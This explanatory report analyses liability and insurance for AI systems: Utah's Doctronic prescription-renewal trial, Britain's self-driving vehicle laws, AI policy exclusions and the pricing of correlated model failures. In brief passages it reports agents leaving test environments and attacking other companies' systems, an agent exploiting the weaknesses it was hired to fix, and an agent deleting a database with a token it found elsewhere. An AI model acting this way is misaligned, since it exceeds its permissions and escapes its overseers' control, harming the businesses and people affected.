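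The agreement does not require new reviews when Doctronic changes its model, even though it includes a proposal in which Doctronic promises "feedback loops that incorporate clinical outcomes into AI training protocols" and regular updates to the system's safety settings. According to JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, however, Doctronic has said it will not train future models on patient data. These statements could both be true if the company learns from overall results and adjusts the system's instructions by hand, but those adjustments would also change which prescriptions the system renews.

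By the 3/n rule, 250 reviews without an error would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 1.2%. Adding 1,000 clean reviews from the second phase would lower the limit to 0.24%. But these limits apply only to the version that the doctors reviewed. If Doctronic replaced the model after the 250th patient, the new version would enter the second phase without any doctor having checked its decisions in advance. An FDA change control plan would at least require the new version to pass agreed tests first.

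Sampling in the third phase might not catch a bad update quickly. Suppose the system handles 1,000 renewals a month and an update makes ten of them dangerous. A 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten, and a 10% sample about 65%. The doctor who reads that file must also recognise the danger.

The state can impose extra safeguards, end the trial at any time and ask for more information in Doctronic's monthly reports. But the agreement doesn't expressly require Doctronic to report a new version of its system, and the state would have to know about the change before it could respond.

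### The first results

In May, the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the reviewing physicians were Doctronic's own.

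These figures look much worse than the 99.2% match with doctors that Doctronic advertised at launch, but they measure something else:

| Agreement | Cases | What counted as agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 99.2% | 500 urgent-care video or phone visits, before the trial | The AI's treatment plan was in line with the clinician's |
| 91% | Renewals the AI recommended in Utah | The first physician would also renew, given what the AI had gathered |
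| 97% | The same renewals | Either the first physician or a second one would renew |
| 69% | Requests the AI referred to a physician | The physician thought the referral appropriate |

The urgent-care study, which Doctronic's two founders co-wrote, tested what the AI would do about a new complaint. A renewal instead requires judging whether a drug that someone has taken for years is still right for them. The study's measure was also fairly loose. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of visits, so in at least 18% the two disagreed about the illness but still had matching plans. This can easily happen in urgent care, where several minor illnesses have the same treatment.

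The closest Utah equivalent to an overall match rate counts agreement on both renewals and referrals. Of every 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend renewing 720, and the first physician would agree with about 655. The AI would refer the other 280, and the physician would agree with about 193. They would therefore agree on about 848 requests, or 85%. In 87 of the disagreements, the AI was too cautious, and in the other 65 it would have renewed without information that the physician wanted.

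The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because a second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, and usually sided with the AI. If second physicians had also reviewed the renewals that the first had approved, they would presumably have questioned some of those. Slides that the State of Utah prepared for its medical board include a fairer comparison, in which physicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with one another.

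Even so, a reviewer who relies on what the AI gathered can't detect what it failed to ask or what the patient left out. Anthropic's testers often approved dangerous commands, so the physicians' agreement with the AI may also partly reflect a habit of approving, although the physicians questioned one renewal in eleven.

According to the state's page on the trial, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months, and Doctronic had rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. The state did not yet have good evidence of benefits.

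Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would help patients whom the AI refers to a doctor needlessly, but the results so far come from the current, more cautious version. If the tuned system correctly renewed all 87 requests that were referred needlessly, but also renewed 19 of the 193 that did need a doctor, physicians would question 84 of 826 renewals, or 10.2%, up from 9.0%. In a small monthly sample, that increase would look like chance. The state has said it is in no hurry to make the system less cautious.

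In August, seven months after the launch, the trial was still in its first phase. That is surprisingly long for 250 patients, since Doctronic had told Utah that it served tens of thousands of people a day. Few of those people may have wanted renewals in Utah, or the physicians may have been working through 250 reviews per category rather than 250 in total. On October 12, *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) still described the reduction in human oversight as a future step. The agreement's twelve-month term ended later that month. Doctronic could request one extension of up to a year, but neither the company nor the state appears to have announced one.

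### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the trial immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every renewal requires a clinician to consider the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who renew without this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

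The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a physician was still approving every renewal, and that the board's role was advisory. They also complained that the board had acted outside a public meeting. The board held a public meeting on May 21 and unanimously ratified its letter, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

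The state's reply is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but it deals less with the later phases, which are the point of the trial. The American College of Physicians has objected specifically to letting AI approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time.

The *Policy Memorandum* (2026) from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave a fuller defence. Doctors often approve renewals from a queue without much individual review, and Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval, so the board's picture of a careful reassessment at each renewal seems somewhat idealised. Patients who cannot get a renewal may also stop taking a drug they need. But the memorandum concedes that a pharmacist or emergency doctor can see and talk to the patient, and that missing information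 matters most for patients with chronic illness, like Doctronic's.

The memorandum also supports the board's complaint that the state should have consulted it. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards publicly raised concerns, the state proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and adding questions about bleeding before each renewal of three drugs that prevent clots. It also proposed a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. The state had originally approved all of these drugs without those conditions. It later told the board that it had removed one drug, presumably flecainide.

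### Who pays if a renewal injures someone

Suppose that in the third phase the AI renews a blood thinner for a woman who has started taking ibuprofen every day, and she has a severe bleed. She could sue Doctronic for negligence, but a court would have to decide whether to compare the AI with a careful doctor or Doctronic with a careful software company. She could also sue the doctor named on the prescription. The doctor might argue that they owed her no duty because they had never dealt with her, and the state's promise not to discipline them would not determine whether they were liable to her.

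Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the courts "have not worked that out", mostly because nobody has asked them to. She doesn't oppose the trial, and argues in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) that it deserves "thoughtful analysis" because many patients struggle to see a doctor. But she warns that once people have accepted an AI system, its supplier may be able to make significant changes with less scrutiny than the system first received. Utah's agreement has no rule on new versions, which supports her concern.

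Doctronic's own terms of service were a more immediate obstacle. According to the state's memorandum, Doctronic denied in them that it could be liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would be $200 unless a patient paid for more than 50 renewals in six months. The state proposed deleting the denial and lifting the cap for claims about renewals in the trial, and its slides for the board list changes to the terms "to clarify liability". These changes also affect the insurance. Liability insurance generally pays only what the policyholder legally owes, so if a court had enforced the old cap, the insurer might have paid the woman only $200, however high the policy's limit.

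Little is known about the policy. Doctronic describes it as the first of its kind, and *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that it holds the AI to the same standard as a doctor. An insurer can promise to pay as if that standard applied, but only courts and lawmakers can make it the legal standard. Doctronic's agreement with Utah requires the company to have enough "financial resources" to run the system responsibly, but does not require insurance.

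Doctronic does not appear to have published the insurer's name or the policy's price, exclusions or limits. One faulty update could injure many people, so it matters whether the limit applies to each patient or to all claims in a year.

It is also not public whose fault triggers the policy. The AI is not a legal person, so the policy might require proof that someone at Doctronic was careless. It might instead pay whenever the AI does something that would be malpractice if a doctor did it. The second kind would be far more useful to the woman with the bleed, because she would not have to find out how Doctronic built or tested its system. The reviewing physician's own insurance may also cover a mistake during the first phase, but it may not later. Medical Protection, a British organisation that supports doctors facing claims, helps members with cases involving AI only if the system is not fully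 autonomous and a human makes the decision.

Doctronic has also not disclosed how changes to the model affect the cover. If the policy covers only the version the insurer assessed, an update could leave patients without insurance, and they would have no way of knowing. If it covers every version, the insurer has agreed to pay for mistakes made by future versions, and would want notice of changes and a right to inspect them. Utah could resolve much of this without a new law, because the agreement already allows it to add safeguards. It could require Doctronic to publish the policy's main terms, record which version made each decision, and return to full physician review after any significant change to the model.

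## Britain's law for self-driving vehicles: the insurer pays first

Under Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the motor insurer compensates people injured by a self-driving vehicle without proof that anyone was careless, then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Doctronic's patients, by contrast, don't know whether its insurer would pay without proof that someone at the company was careless. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also makes a company answerable to the government for how the vehicle drives. Neither Act has had much effect yet, because Britain does not appear to have authorised any self-driving vehicle.

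### Paying the victim

Normally, a cyclist injured by a car must show that the driver was careless before the driver's insurer has to pay. The 2018 Act removes that requirement if the vehicle was driving itself, meaning that nobody was controlling it or needed to monitor it. If the vehicle caused the accident, even partly, the insurer is liable for deaths, injuries and most property damage, and the victim does not have to prove a defect. The person in the driving seat can also claim for injuries, whereas ordinary compulsory insurance covers drivers only for what they owe to others, as the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains.

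Insurers cannot reduce this liability through a policy's wording, except when someone has altered the vehicle's software or failed to update it. An exclusion for losses caused by AI, which some insurers now add to other policies, would have no effect. Victims can still receive less compensation if they were careless themselves. If a cyclist was riding without lights, for example, the court treats the vehicle's behaviour as the insurer's fault, weighs that fault against the cyclist's, and reduces the compensation.

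Once the insurer has settled, anyone else who was liable to the victim becomes liable to the insurer. The insurer, rather than the victim, then has to prove a defect or negligence. It is better at this than most victims because it can hire engineers and wait years for a result. If 40 of its customers' cars crash in the same way after an update, it can also see a pattern that none of the victims could.

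### Who answers for the driving

Under the 2024 Act, the government may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. Each authorised vehicle must have a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet this test. That company must be competent, of good repute and financially sound.

Some self-driving features need a person in the driving seat who can take over. That person must be awake, sober and licensed, but does not have to watch the road. According to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by the law firm CMS, they are immune from criminal liability for how the car drives itself. The immunity ends if the car asks the person to take over and they do not do so within the time allowed. The 2024 Act does not fix that time, but an international rule on automated lane keeping sets a minimum of ten seconds. The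 government must also set requirements designed to ensure that the car copes safely if nobody responds.

This avoids much of the problem in Tempe and Key Largo, where the drivers had to notice the danger themselves. It still depends on the software detecting its own limits, because a car that misclassifies an unsafe gap in traffic as safe will not request help.

If nobody in the vehicle is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey, detect problems and respond to them. Using a driverless vehicle without such an operator is a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the vehicle kills someone.

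After a single traffic offence, the government can fine the authorised company, order it to compensate road users, or suspend the vehicle's authorisation. Hiding safety information is a crime. The maximum sentence is 14 years if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. After the Tempe crash, by contrast, prosecutors charged only the safety driver.

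### What happens when the software changes

The authorised company remains responsible after every update, and the government must monitor how authorised vehicles perform and publish a report each year. The government has not decided which updates will need a new authorisation, and the Department for Transport asked the public about this in December 2025. One option would be to require a change control plan like those for American medical devices.

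Under the 2024 Act, the government can authorise all vehicles of one type together, but it must define the type so that its assessment applies equally to each of them. This works for a fleet in which every car receives the same update, but it would not work if each car learned separately from the roads its owner uses. The cars would gradually come to drive differently, and the assessment might no longer be true of any of them.

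The safety standard is also unfinished. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, proposes that self-driving vehicles should be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than average human driving, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. Some respondents to an earlier consultation named continuous learning across a fleet as a behaviour to expect of automated vehicles, but the department did not include it in its draft principles.

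### What is on British roads

The government cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved those principles. It plans to bring the whole 2024 Act into effect by 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *Shaping the Future of Automated Vehicles*.

London has a robotaxi service, but its cars have human drivers. Transport for London, the city's transport authority, licensed the cars in August (Ingham, 2026, *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London*). Uber and the British company Wayve launched the service in September with a driver ready to intervene (Associated Press, 2026, *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets*). *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the cars are licensed as private hire vehicles, which must have a human driver. A separate permit for driverless services had existed since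 May, but nobody had used it.

In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported that no fully driverless passenger service had launched in Europe, although companies hoped to start in London by the end of the year. The government issues the permits but needs consent from Transport for London, which had not yet published guidance on how it would decide.

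The insurer-first rule probably does not cover the Uber cars, London's first robotaxis. They rely on a person to monitor them, the kind of supervision that failed in Tempe, and a car that someone has to monitor is not "driving itself" under the 2018 Act. A pedestrian hit by one would therefore have to prove that the driver or one of the companies was careless. The driver would have no immunity either.

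A driverless taxi with a permit might not be covered either. Until the government can authorise vehicles, the 2018 Act applies only to vehicles on an official list of those that can safely drive themselves. As the two Acts are worded, the government would need to list a driverless taxi before its passengers and the people around it had this protection.

### A collision after an update

Suppose the whole system is in force in 2029, and a man owns a car with an authorised self-driving feature. One night the car installs an update that makes it brake earlier for stationary vehicles but also underestimate the speed of bicycles. The next day, while driving itself, the car turns right at a junction across the path of a cyclist. She breaks her leg, and her losses come to £60,000. The owner hurts his wrist, which costs him £8,000.

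The owner's motor insurer pays both of them, once it has confirmed that the car was driving itself. If the owner had been driving, the same insurer would have paid the cyclist only if she could show that he was careless. He would have received nothing for his wrist unless he had bought extra cover.

The insurer then tries to recover £68,000 from the car's manufacturer or the authorised company, which may be difficult. The 2024 Act makes the company answer to the government, but the insurer still has to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability. Unless the Law Commission's review changes the rule, British product liability depends on whether the car was safe when the owner bought it. This car was, so the insurer would do better to argue that the company tested the update carelessly.

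If the insurer fails to recover the payout from the company that released the bad update, its customers bear the cost through their premiums and the company pays nothing. The cyclist is still compensated, but as with the heating controller, the company has little financial reason to prevent such accidents. Insurers could partly correct this by charging more to cover cars that run the company's software, which would make those cars harder to sell.

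### The data the insurer needs

The insurer first needs to know whether the self-driving feature was on. The Department for Transport expects cars to record when they start and stop driving themselves, when a person brakes or steers, and when they detect a collision. After a collision, the car would also store sensor data and the steering, braking and acceleration that the software requested. These records should show that the car detected the cyclist and turned anyway.

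To blame the update, the insurer must also know which version the car was running. The software version is not in the department's summary of the likely data, but the insurer could work it out from the time of the crash if the company recorded when each car installed each update. If the company had kept both the old and new versions, an engineer could compare them, as with Composer, by replaying the sensor data from the crash.

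Insurers do not yet have a general right to any of this. The government accepts that it may need to make companies share data with them, and is considering whether to make companies keep the data for 39 months. That would cover the three years in which an injured person can normally sue, plus three months to retrieve the data. But 39 months may be too short for the insurer's own claim, which begins only after it has settled with the victim. If the cyclist sued after 35 months and settled a year later, the company could already have deleted the data. An insurer that heard about the crash promptly could ask for a copy, but some claims arrive late. In England, for example, an injured child's three years do not begin until the child turns 18.

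### If the owner had refused the update

The update caused the junction accident, so the owner would have avoided it by refusing the update. Suppose instead that he refused the update and his car hit a stationary van because the old software failed to brake, a failure the update would have prevented. The van's driver still receives full compensation. But the policy may let the insurer recover that money from the owner, and may exclude his own injuries, if he knew or should have known that the update was "safety-critical".

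An update is safety-critical if using the vehicle without it would be unsafe. The law firm Mills & Reeve called this definition circular when the 2018 Act was still a bill. It is especially unhelpful when an update removes one danger and adds another, because the owner could reasonably argue that his car was safer at junctions without the update. A clear warning from the company would help establish what he should have known. The company could avoid most such disputes by switching off the self-driving feature until the owner installs the update.

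The accident must also be a direct result of the missing update. If a car running the old software hit a pedestrian for an unrelated reason, the owner's refusal to install the update would not affect his cover.

The same rules apply if an insured person alters the software in a way the policy prohibits. Someone else on the policy, such as the owner's wife, keeps her own cover if she did not know at the time that the policy prohibited the alteration. Since January 2026, the criminal offence of tampering with a vehicle has extended to its self-driving software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*.

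### What insurers learn from driverless fleets

The best-known figures on how often driving software causes claims come from Waymo, the American driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, and Swiss Re, which insures other insurers. They compared liability claims against Waymo's cars over 25.3 million miles with Swiss Re's data on human drivers. Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, while human drivers would have had about 78 and 26 over the same distance. The government quotes these results in *Automated vehicles* as reductions of 88% and 92%.

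Two injury claims are too few for a precise estimate. By the usual statistical method, a count of two is consistent with a long-run average of up to about seven, so the true reduction in injury claims could be as low as 72%, which would still be impressive. Claims also arrive months or years after an accident, which can make recent miles look safer than they were.

Waymo's own researchers compared crashes instead of claims, using 56.7 million miles of driving to January 2025. They found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo supplied the data on its own cars for both comparisons. The London Assembly Transport Committee is not convinced that results from American cities will hold on London's more complex roads. Waymo has also updated its software over the years, so the older miles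 are weaker evidence of how safe its current cars are.

Some insurers already charge different rates depending on whether a person or software is driving. In January 2026, the American insurer Lemonade announced that it would roughly halve its price per mile for Tesla owners while Tesla's Full Self-Driving software was on. Despite its name, this software needs a driver to supervise it. The discount is Lemonade's own figure, based partly on data from Tesla's cars, and it does not prove that the software is twice as safe, because drivers may use it mostly on safer roads. Suppose that people and the software both have one accident per million miles on motorways and four in cities. If people use the software only on motorways and drive themselves only in cities, the software will appear four times safer even though it drives no better than they do.

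An insurer can accept this, because it can price those miles from the cost of their claims without knowing why that cost is low. But a discount encourages people to use the software more. If they start to use it in cities, the price will be too low until the insurer has seen enough claims to correct it.

### Could the same model cover software agents?

The British system depends on several things that roads already had before cars could drive themselves. Most software agents lack them:

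| What the system relies on | Self-driving vehicle | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Nearly every vehicle must have it | No general requirement |
| Registration | A number plate leads to the keeper and the insurer | MJ Rathbun's operator remained anonymous |
| Visible accidents | A collision has a time and a place | An insecure login page can go unnoticed for months |
| Harm that is easy to define | Mostly injury and damage to property | Often lost money, data or reputation |
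| A fallback if there is no insurance | The Motor Insurers' Bureau, an industry body that compensates victims of uninsured drivers | None |

Even for self-driving vehicles, the government is still working out how the fallback will apply.

Parliament could make insurance compulsory for companies that sell or run agents. Enforcing this against individuals would be harder, since anyone can run free software on a home computer. The police can stop an uninsured car on a public road. Agents have no direct equivalent of the road, but they do have to use services such as GitHub or a payment company. If these services checked certificates like those Arbel and colleagues propose, they could also refuse uninsured agents.

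Accidents that go unnoticed are a more basic obstacle, because an insurer cannot pay first if nobody knows about them. PocketOS noticed its deleted database within minutes, so an insurer could have paid for the lost business while the companies argued about Railway's tokens and Cursor's agent. But customers whose records leak through a faulty login page may never connect their losses with the code. Insurer-first payment therefore suits agents whose failures are sudden and easy to trace, such as those that delete data or send payments.

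Doctronic's renewals fall in between. Utah could require insurance as a condition of the trial, and every prescription leaves a record. But the patients are already taking medicine for an illness, so when one gets worse, it may be unclear whether there has been an accident.

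## What insurers exclude, what they now cover, and how a changing risk is priced

British motor insurers have little power to exclude accidents caused by self-driving software. Most other insurers can exclude AI losses, and since January 2026 American insurers have had standard wording for doing so. A few insurers instead sell policies written specifically for AI. Pricing is difficult for all of them because they set prices from past claims, and an AI system can change before any claims involving it arrive.

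### Silent cover

Suppose a hardware shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injure her. The shop's liability policy dates from before chatbots and does not mention AI, so it covers the shop's liability just as it would if an employee had given the advice. Insurers call this silent cover because the policy neither names AI losses nor excludes them. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent in March 2026. Several of the team work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and gains if businesses come to distrust their existing policies.

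Silent cover can suit the customer. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) gives the example of a logistics platform's failure, which may fall under an ordinary cyber or property policy. Some insurers are also comfortable with it. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* treats AI as multiplying familiar risks, so a chatbot that leaks personal information is still a privacy incident.

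But the insurer has collected no premium for the extra risk, and the customer can't be sure the insurer will pay a claim. Insurers may also be underestimating that risk. Nearly half the underwriters in a survey at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI adequately. In another survey, only one business in five had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, and underwriters may have picked better customers than average, so the gap is only weak evidence that insurers underestimate the risk.

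Insurers have faced unclear coverage before, with hacking. After the NotPetya attack of 2017 caused losses under policies written without malware in mind, Lloyd's pressed insurers to state explicitly whether they covered such losses. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects the same to happen with AI, but faster.

### What the standard exclusions remove

Most American general liability policies build on forms drafted by the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk. Coverage A of the standard policy pays for bodily injury and property damage. Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of three optional exclusions, each for losses "arising out of" generative AI:

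| Form | What it removes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Coverage A and Coverage B |
| CG 40 48 | Coverage B only |
| CG 35 08 | Injury and property damage under separate cover for products and completed work |

A company whose agent published an attack like the one on Shambaugh would lose its defamation cover under either of the first two forms. The forms would make little difference to the rental companies in the PocketOS case, because general liability policies mostly do not cover purely financial losses.

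CG 40 48, in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as any machine-learning model with "the ability to create content or responses". Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* traces the definition to government sources and insurance regulators. The definition makes no exception for a locked system or for one whose output a person checks.

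The word "responses" may extend the exclusion well beyond chatbots. A heating controller responds to cheap electricity by switching on a heater, and a scan reader responds to an image with a diagnosis. An insurer could argue that both fit the definition. The policyholder would reply that the form has "generative" in its title and gives text, images, audio, video and code as examples. The policyholder's argument seems stronger, because American courts generally resolve ambiguity in an exclusion against the insurer.

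Nobody seems to know how many policies now contain these forms. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a report by The Information that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI damage from general liability policies, and that regulators approved more than 80% of the requests. It also cites an estimate that the office's forms underpin about 82% of American property and casualty policies. But an insurer with permission to use an exclusion may attach it to every policy or to none. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer whom Jergler interviewed, sees the rise in filings as a sign that insurers will adopt the exclusions. Chubb's request is somewhat at odds with its advice to customers that AI is not a separate niche.

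Some insurers have gone further than Verisk. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes an exclusion for any claim "in any way involving" the actual or alleged use of generative AI by the policyholder. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They judged that one exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley, for policies covering directors and professional errors, removes cover for 39 of the 55 threats.

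### The coming disputes over "arising out of"

Many American courts require only a loose causal connection to find that a loss "arose out of" something, although they also tend to read exclusions narrowly. The broker Gallagher warns builders in *What construction companies should know* that the CG 40 47 exclusion may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor.

If a builder's chatbot miscalculates how much weight a scaffold can hold and the scaffold collapses on a passer-by, the exclusion clearly applies. Now suppose the chatbot only drew up the delivery schedule, and a careless driver ran someone over while making a delivery. The accident would not have happened at that time without the AI, but the AI did nothing dangerous. A court that applied the exclusion here would leave the builder with very little cover, since AI now has some part in most office work. The hard cases fall between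 these two, such as when an engineer used AI for a first draft of the calculation and then made the fatal mistake while revising it.

The insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies. If faulty machine-control code injures a visitor and nobody can tell whether a programmer or an AI agent wrote the faulty line, the insurer may be unable to rely on an exclusion for AI-written code and may have to pay. Missing records could therefore help the company that should have kept them, although in other settings they tend to hurt it. It would be sensible for insurers to correct this by making good records a condition of cover.

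A software update can also reduce a business's cover without any change to its policy or premium. For example, a business with CG 40 47 attached to its policy may buy ordinary accounting or design software in January and receive a generative feature in a June update from the supplier. The business then has less cover from June onwards, even if it never noticed the new feature.

### Cyber policies and the missing hacker

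A business that loses general liability cover may not be able to rely on its cyber insurance instead. Cyber policies typically cover ransom payments, lost business, data recovery and legal costs. But Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* explains that payment often depends on a defined event, such as "unauthorized access" or a "security failure". An agent with a valid password and permission to be in the system may cause the same damage without either event occurring.

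The issue became more urgent in 2026, when several AI companies disclosed that their agents had left test environments and attacked other companies' systems without direct human instruction. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report from August, found that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policy wording. In its example, a company lets an agent into its network to repair security weaknesses, and the agent exploits one of them, moves through the network and exposes private data.

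The PocketOS case is harder because the agent used a valid token, but one it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS could argue that nobody had authorised this use. Its insurer could answer that the agent was working for PocketOS, with files PocketOS had let it read. If the policy also covered accidental interruptions, they would not need to settle whether the use was authorised.

Most insurers seem to want to keep this business. Greg Eskins of the broker Marsh told Reuters that underwriters see the importance of covering such events, and insurers are mostly clarifying their wording instead of adding exclusions. QBE says that if AI leads to a conventional cyber incident, the policy still covers the losses. Beazley says it is developing new cover.

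The exclusions under discussion concern two situations: a single model's failure that causes losses at many companies, and an agent that works as designed but makes an expensive decision, like the one that committed Heyneman to a sponsorship in Davos. Some insurers may not count the second as a cyber event. This is defensible, because a bad contract is a business loss even if software signed it, but the customer then needs a different policy. A professional liability policy might cover the loss, unless it contains one of the broad exclusions.

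### Policies written for AI

Specialist policies remove much of this uncertainty by naming AI failures as the thing they cover. Leung and colleagues could compare only public descriptions, because insurers generally keep the contracts themselves private. The main products differ in what triggers payment:

| Cover | Trigger | Advertised limit | Treatment of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure, sold with Mosaic | The model misses an agreed accuracy target | €15 million | Covers drift; Munich Re examines how the customer updates and monitors the model |
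| Armilla | Liability for errors by an AI model | $25 million | Marketed as covering falling performance |
| AIUC | Liability for failures of an AI agent | $50 million | Linked to a certificate with tests every quarter |

Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, has sold AI insurance called aiSure since 2018. Munich Re says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the cover needs "no legal liability element". So if a fraud detector misses a fraud that its maker guaranteed it would catch, the customer is compensated without having to prove negligence or a defect. A separate version covers companies for errors by their own AI. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB has sold AI liability insurance to small businesses since March 2026.

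An accuracy target suits a system that makes many small, checkable decisions. Suppose an AI scan reader has a true tumour detection rate of 90%, and the insurer must pay if the rate measured over a year falls below 88%. At a hospital with 200 tumour patients a year, the system would miss the target by chance about one year in seven. With 2,000 patients, that would happen less than once in 500 years. Munich Re describes this kind of insurance as suited to frequent, inexpensive errors. It would be much less useful for an agent that makes rare but costly errors, such as deleting a database.

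The public descriptions deal best with falling accuracy in a model that stays the same. Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) distinguish two causes. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a clinic starts to receive low-resolution scans. In concept drift, the inputs look the same but the right answer changes, as when a new strain of infection makes familiar blood results more dangerous. Munich Re's website gives an example of a model for assessing loan applicants that is insured against both drifting data and shifts in borrowers' behaviour.

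It is less clear whether cover continues after the customer retrains or replaces the model, and Munich Re does not promise this in the published material. An accuracy target could apply to any version, because it measures only results. But Munich Re estimates the chance of underperformance from the model's past performance, and a new version has no track record. A buyer should therefore ask which changes it must report and whether an unreported change would cancel the cover. Doctronic's patients face the same uncertainty about its policy.

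AIUC uses a certificate called AIUC-1. To earn it, an agent must reach set scores in standard tests, which AIUC repeats every quarter, and its maker must have certain safeguards. For instance, the maker must guard against invented answers with filters that check whether an answer has a basis in its sources. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, whereas the general AI management standard ISO 42001 will probably change about every five years. The quarterly schedule is an advantage for a changing system, but it is still slow compared with Cursor, which could have released about 440 versions of Composer between two quarterly tests.

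AIUC-1 also does not cover the company that supplies the underlying model. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures of such suppliers for now. This would leave a serious gap in cover for deployers, such as a hospital whose supplier replaces the model behind its diagnostic tool with a worse one.

### One model, a thousand claims

Insurers want that exclusion because of correlated losses. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. It should expect $10 million in claims whether the losses are independent or not. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year strays from that average, is very different. If the losses are independent, it is

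√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million ≈ $3 million.

If all the customers use one model and it fails for everyone at once, it is

1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million ≈ $99 million.

The insurer must hold money in reserve for bad years, and its investors expect a return on that money. European rules broadly require enough to survive all but the worst year in 200. If losses are independent, the insurer would face about 19 claims in that year, so it needs roughly $9 million beyond the $10 million it collects for expected losses. If investors want an 8% return, this adds $720 to each policy's basic price of $10,000. If the customers all share one model, the insurer needs $990 million instead of $9 million, which adds $79,200 to each policy. Few customers would pay that much to insure against an expected loss of $10,000.

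Spreading customers over several models still leaves much of the risk. With three equally popular models that fail independently, the standard deviation is about $57 million. The real market is close to this, since Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. Many developers keep a second supplier ready, but this protects them less when a model keeps running and gives bad answers than when it goes offline, because somebody has to notice the bad answers before switching.

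Even a rare shared failure dominates the risk. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, model this by letting a common failure occur with probability q. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss does not fall to zero but approaches

q(1 − q) × (average loss in a shared failure − average loss otherwise)².

Suppose the shared failure happens once in 1,000 years and costs every customer $1 million, while ordinary accidents have a 0.9% chance. The expected total is still about $10 million, and the shared failure accounts for only a tenth of it, but the standard deviation is about $31 million, ten times the figure for independent losses. Selling a million policies instead of a thousand would not reduce this risk per policy. The test based on the worst year in 200 would also not capture the shared failure, because it is rarer than that.

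### Why old claims mislead

An update can also make the 1% estimate wrong. Suppose the insurer has seen ten claims a year for three years, and halfway through the fourth year an update doubles the risk to 2%. That year brings about 15 claims. Even with no change in risk, 15 or more claims would occur about once in twelve years, so the insurer may reasonably attribute the rise to chance. If it bases its price on the four-year average, it will charge $11,250 for an expected loss of $20,000 and lose nearly $9 million the following year. Liability claims often arrive long after the harm, so in practice the insurer would probably react even later.

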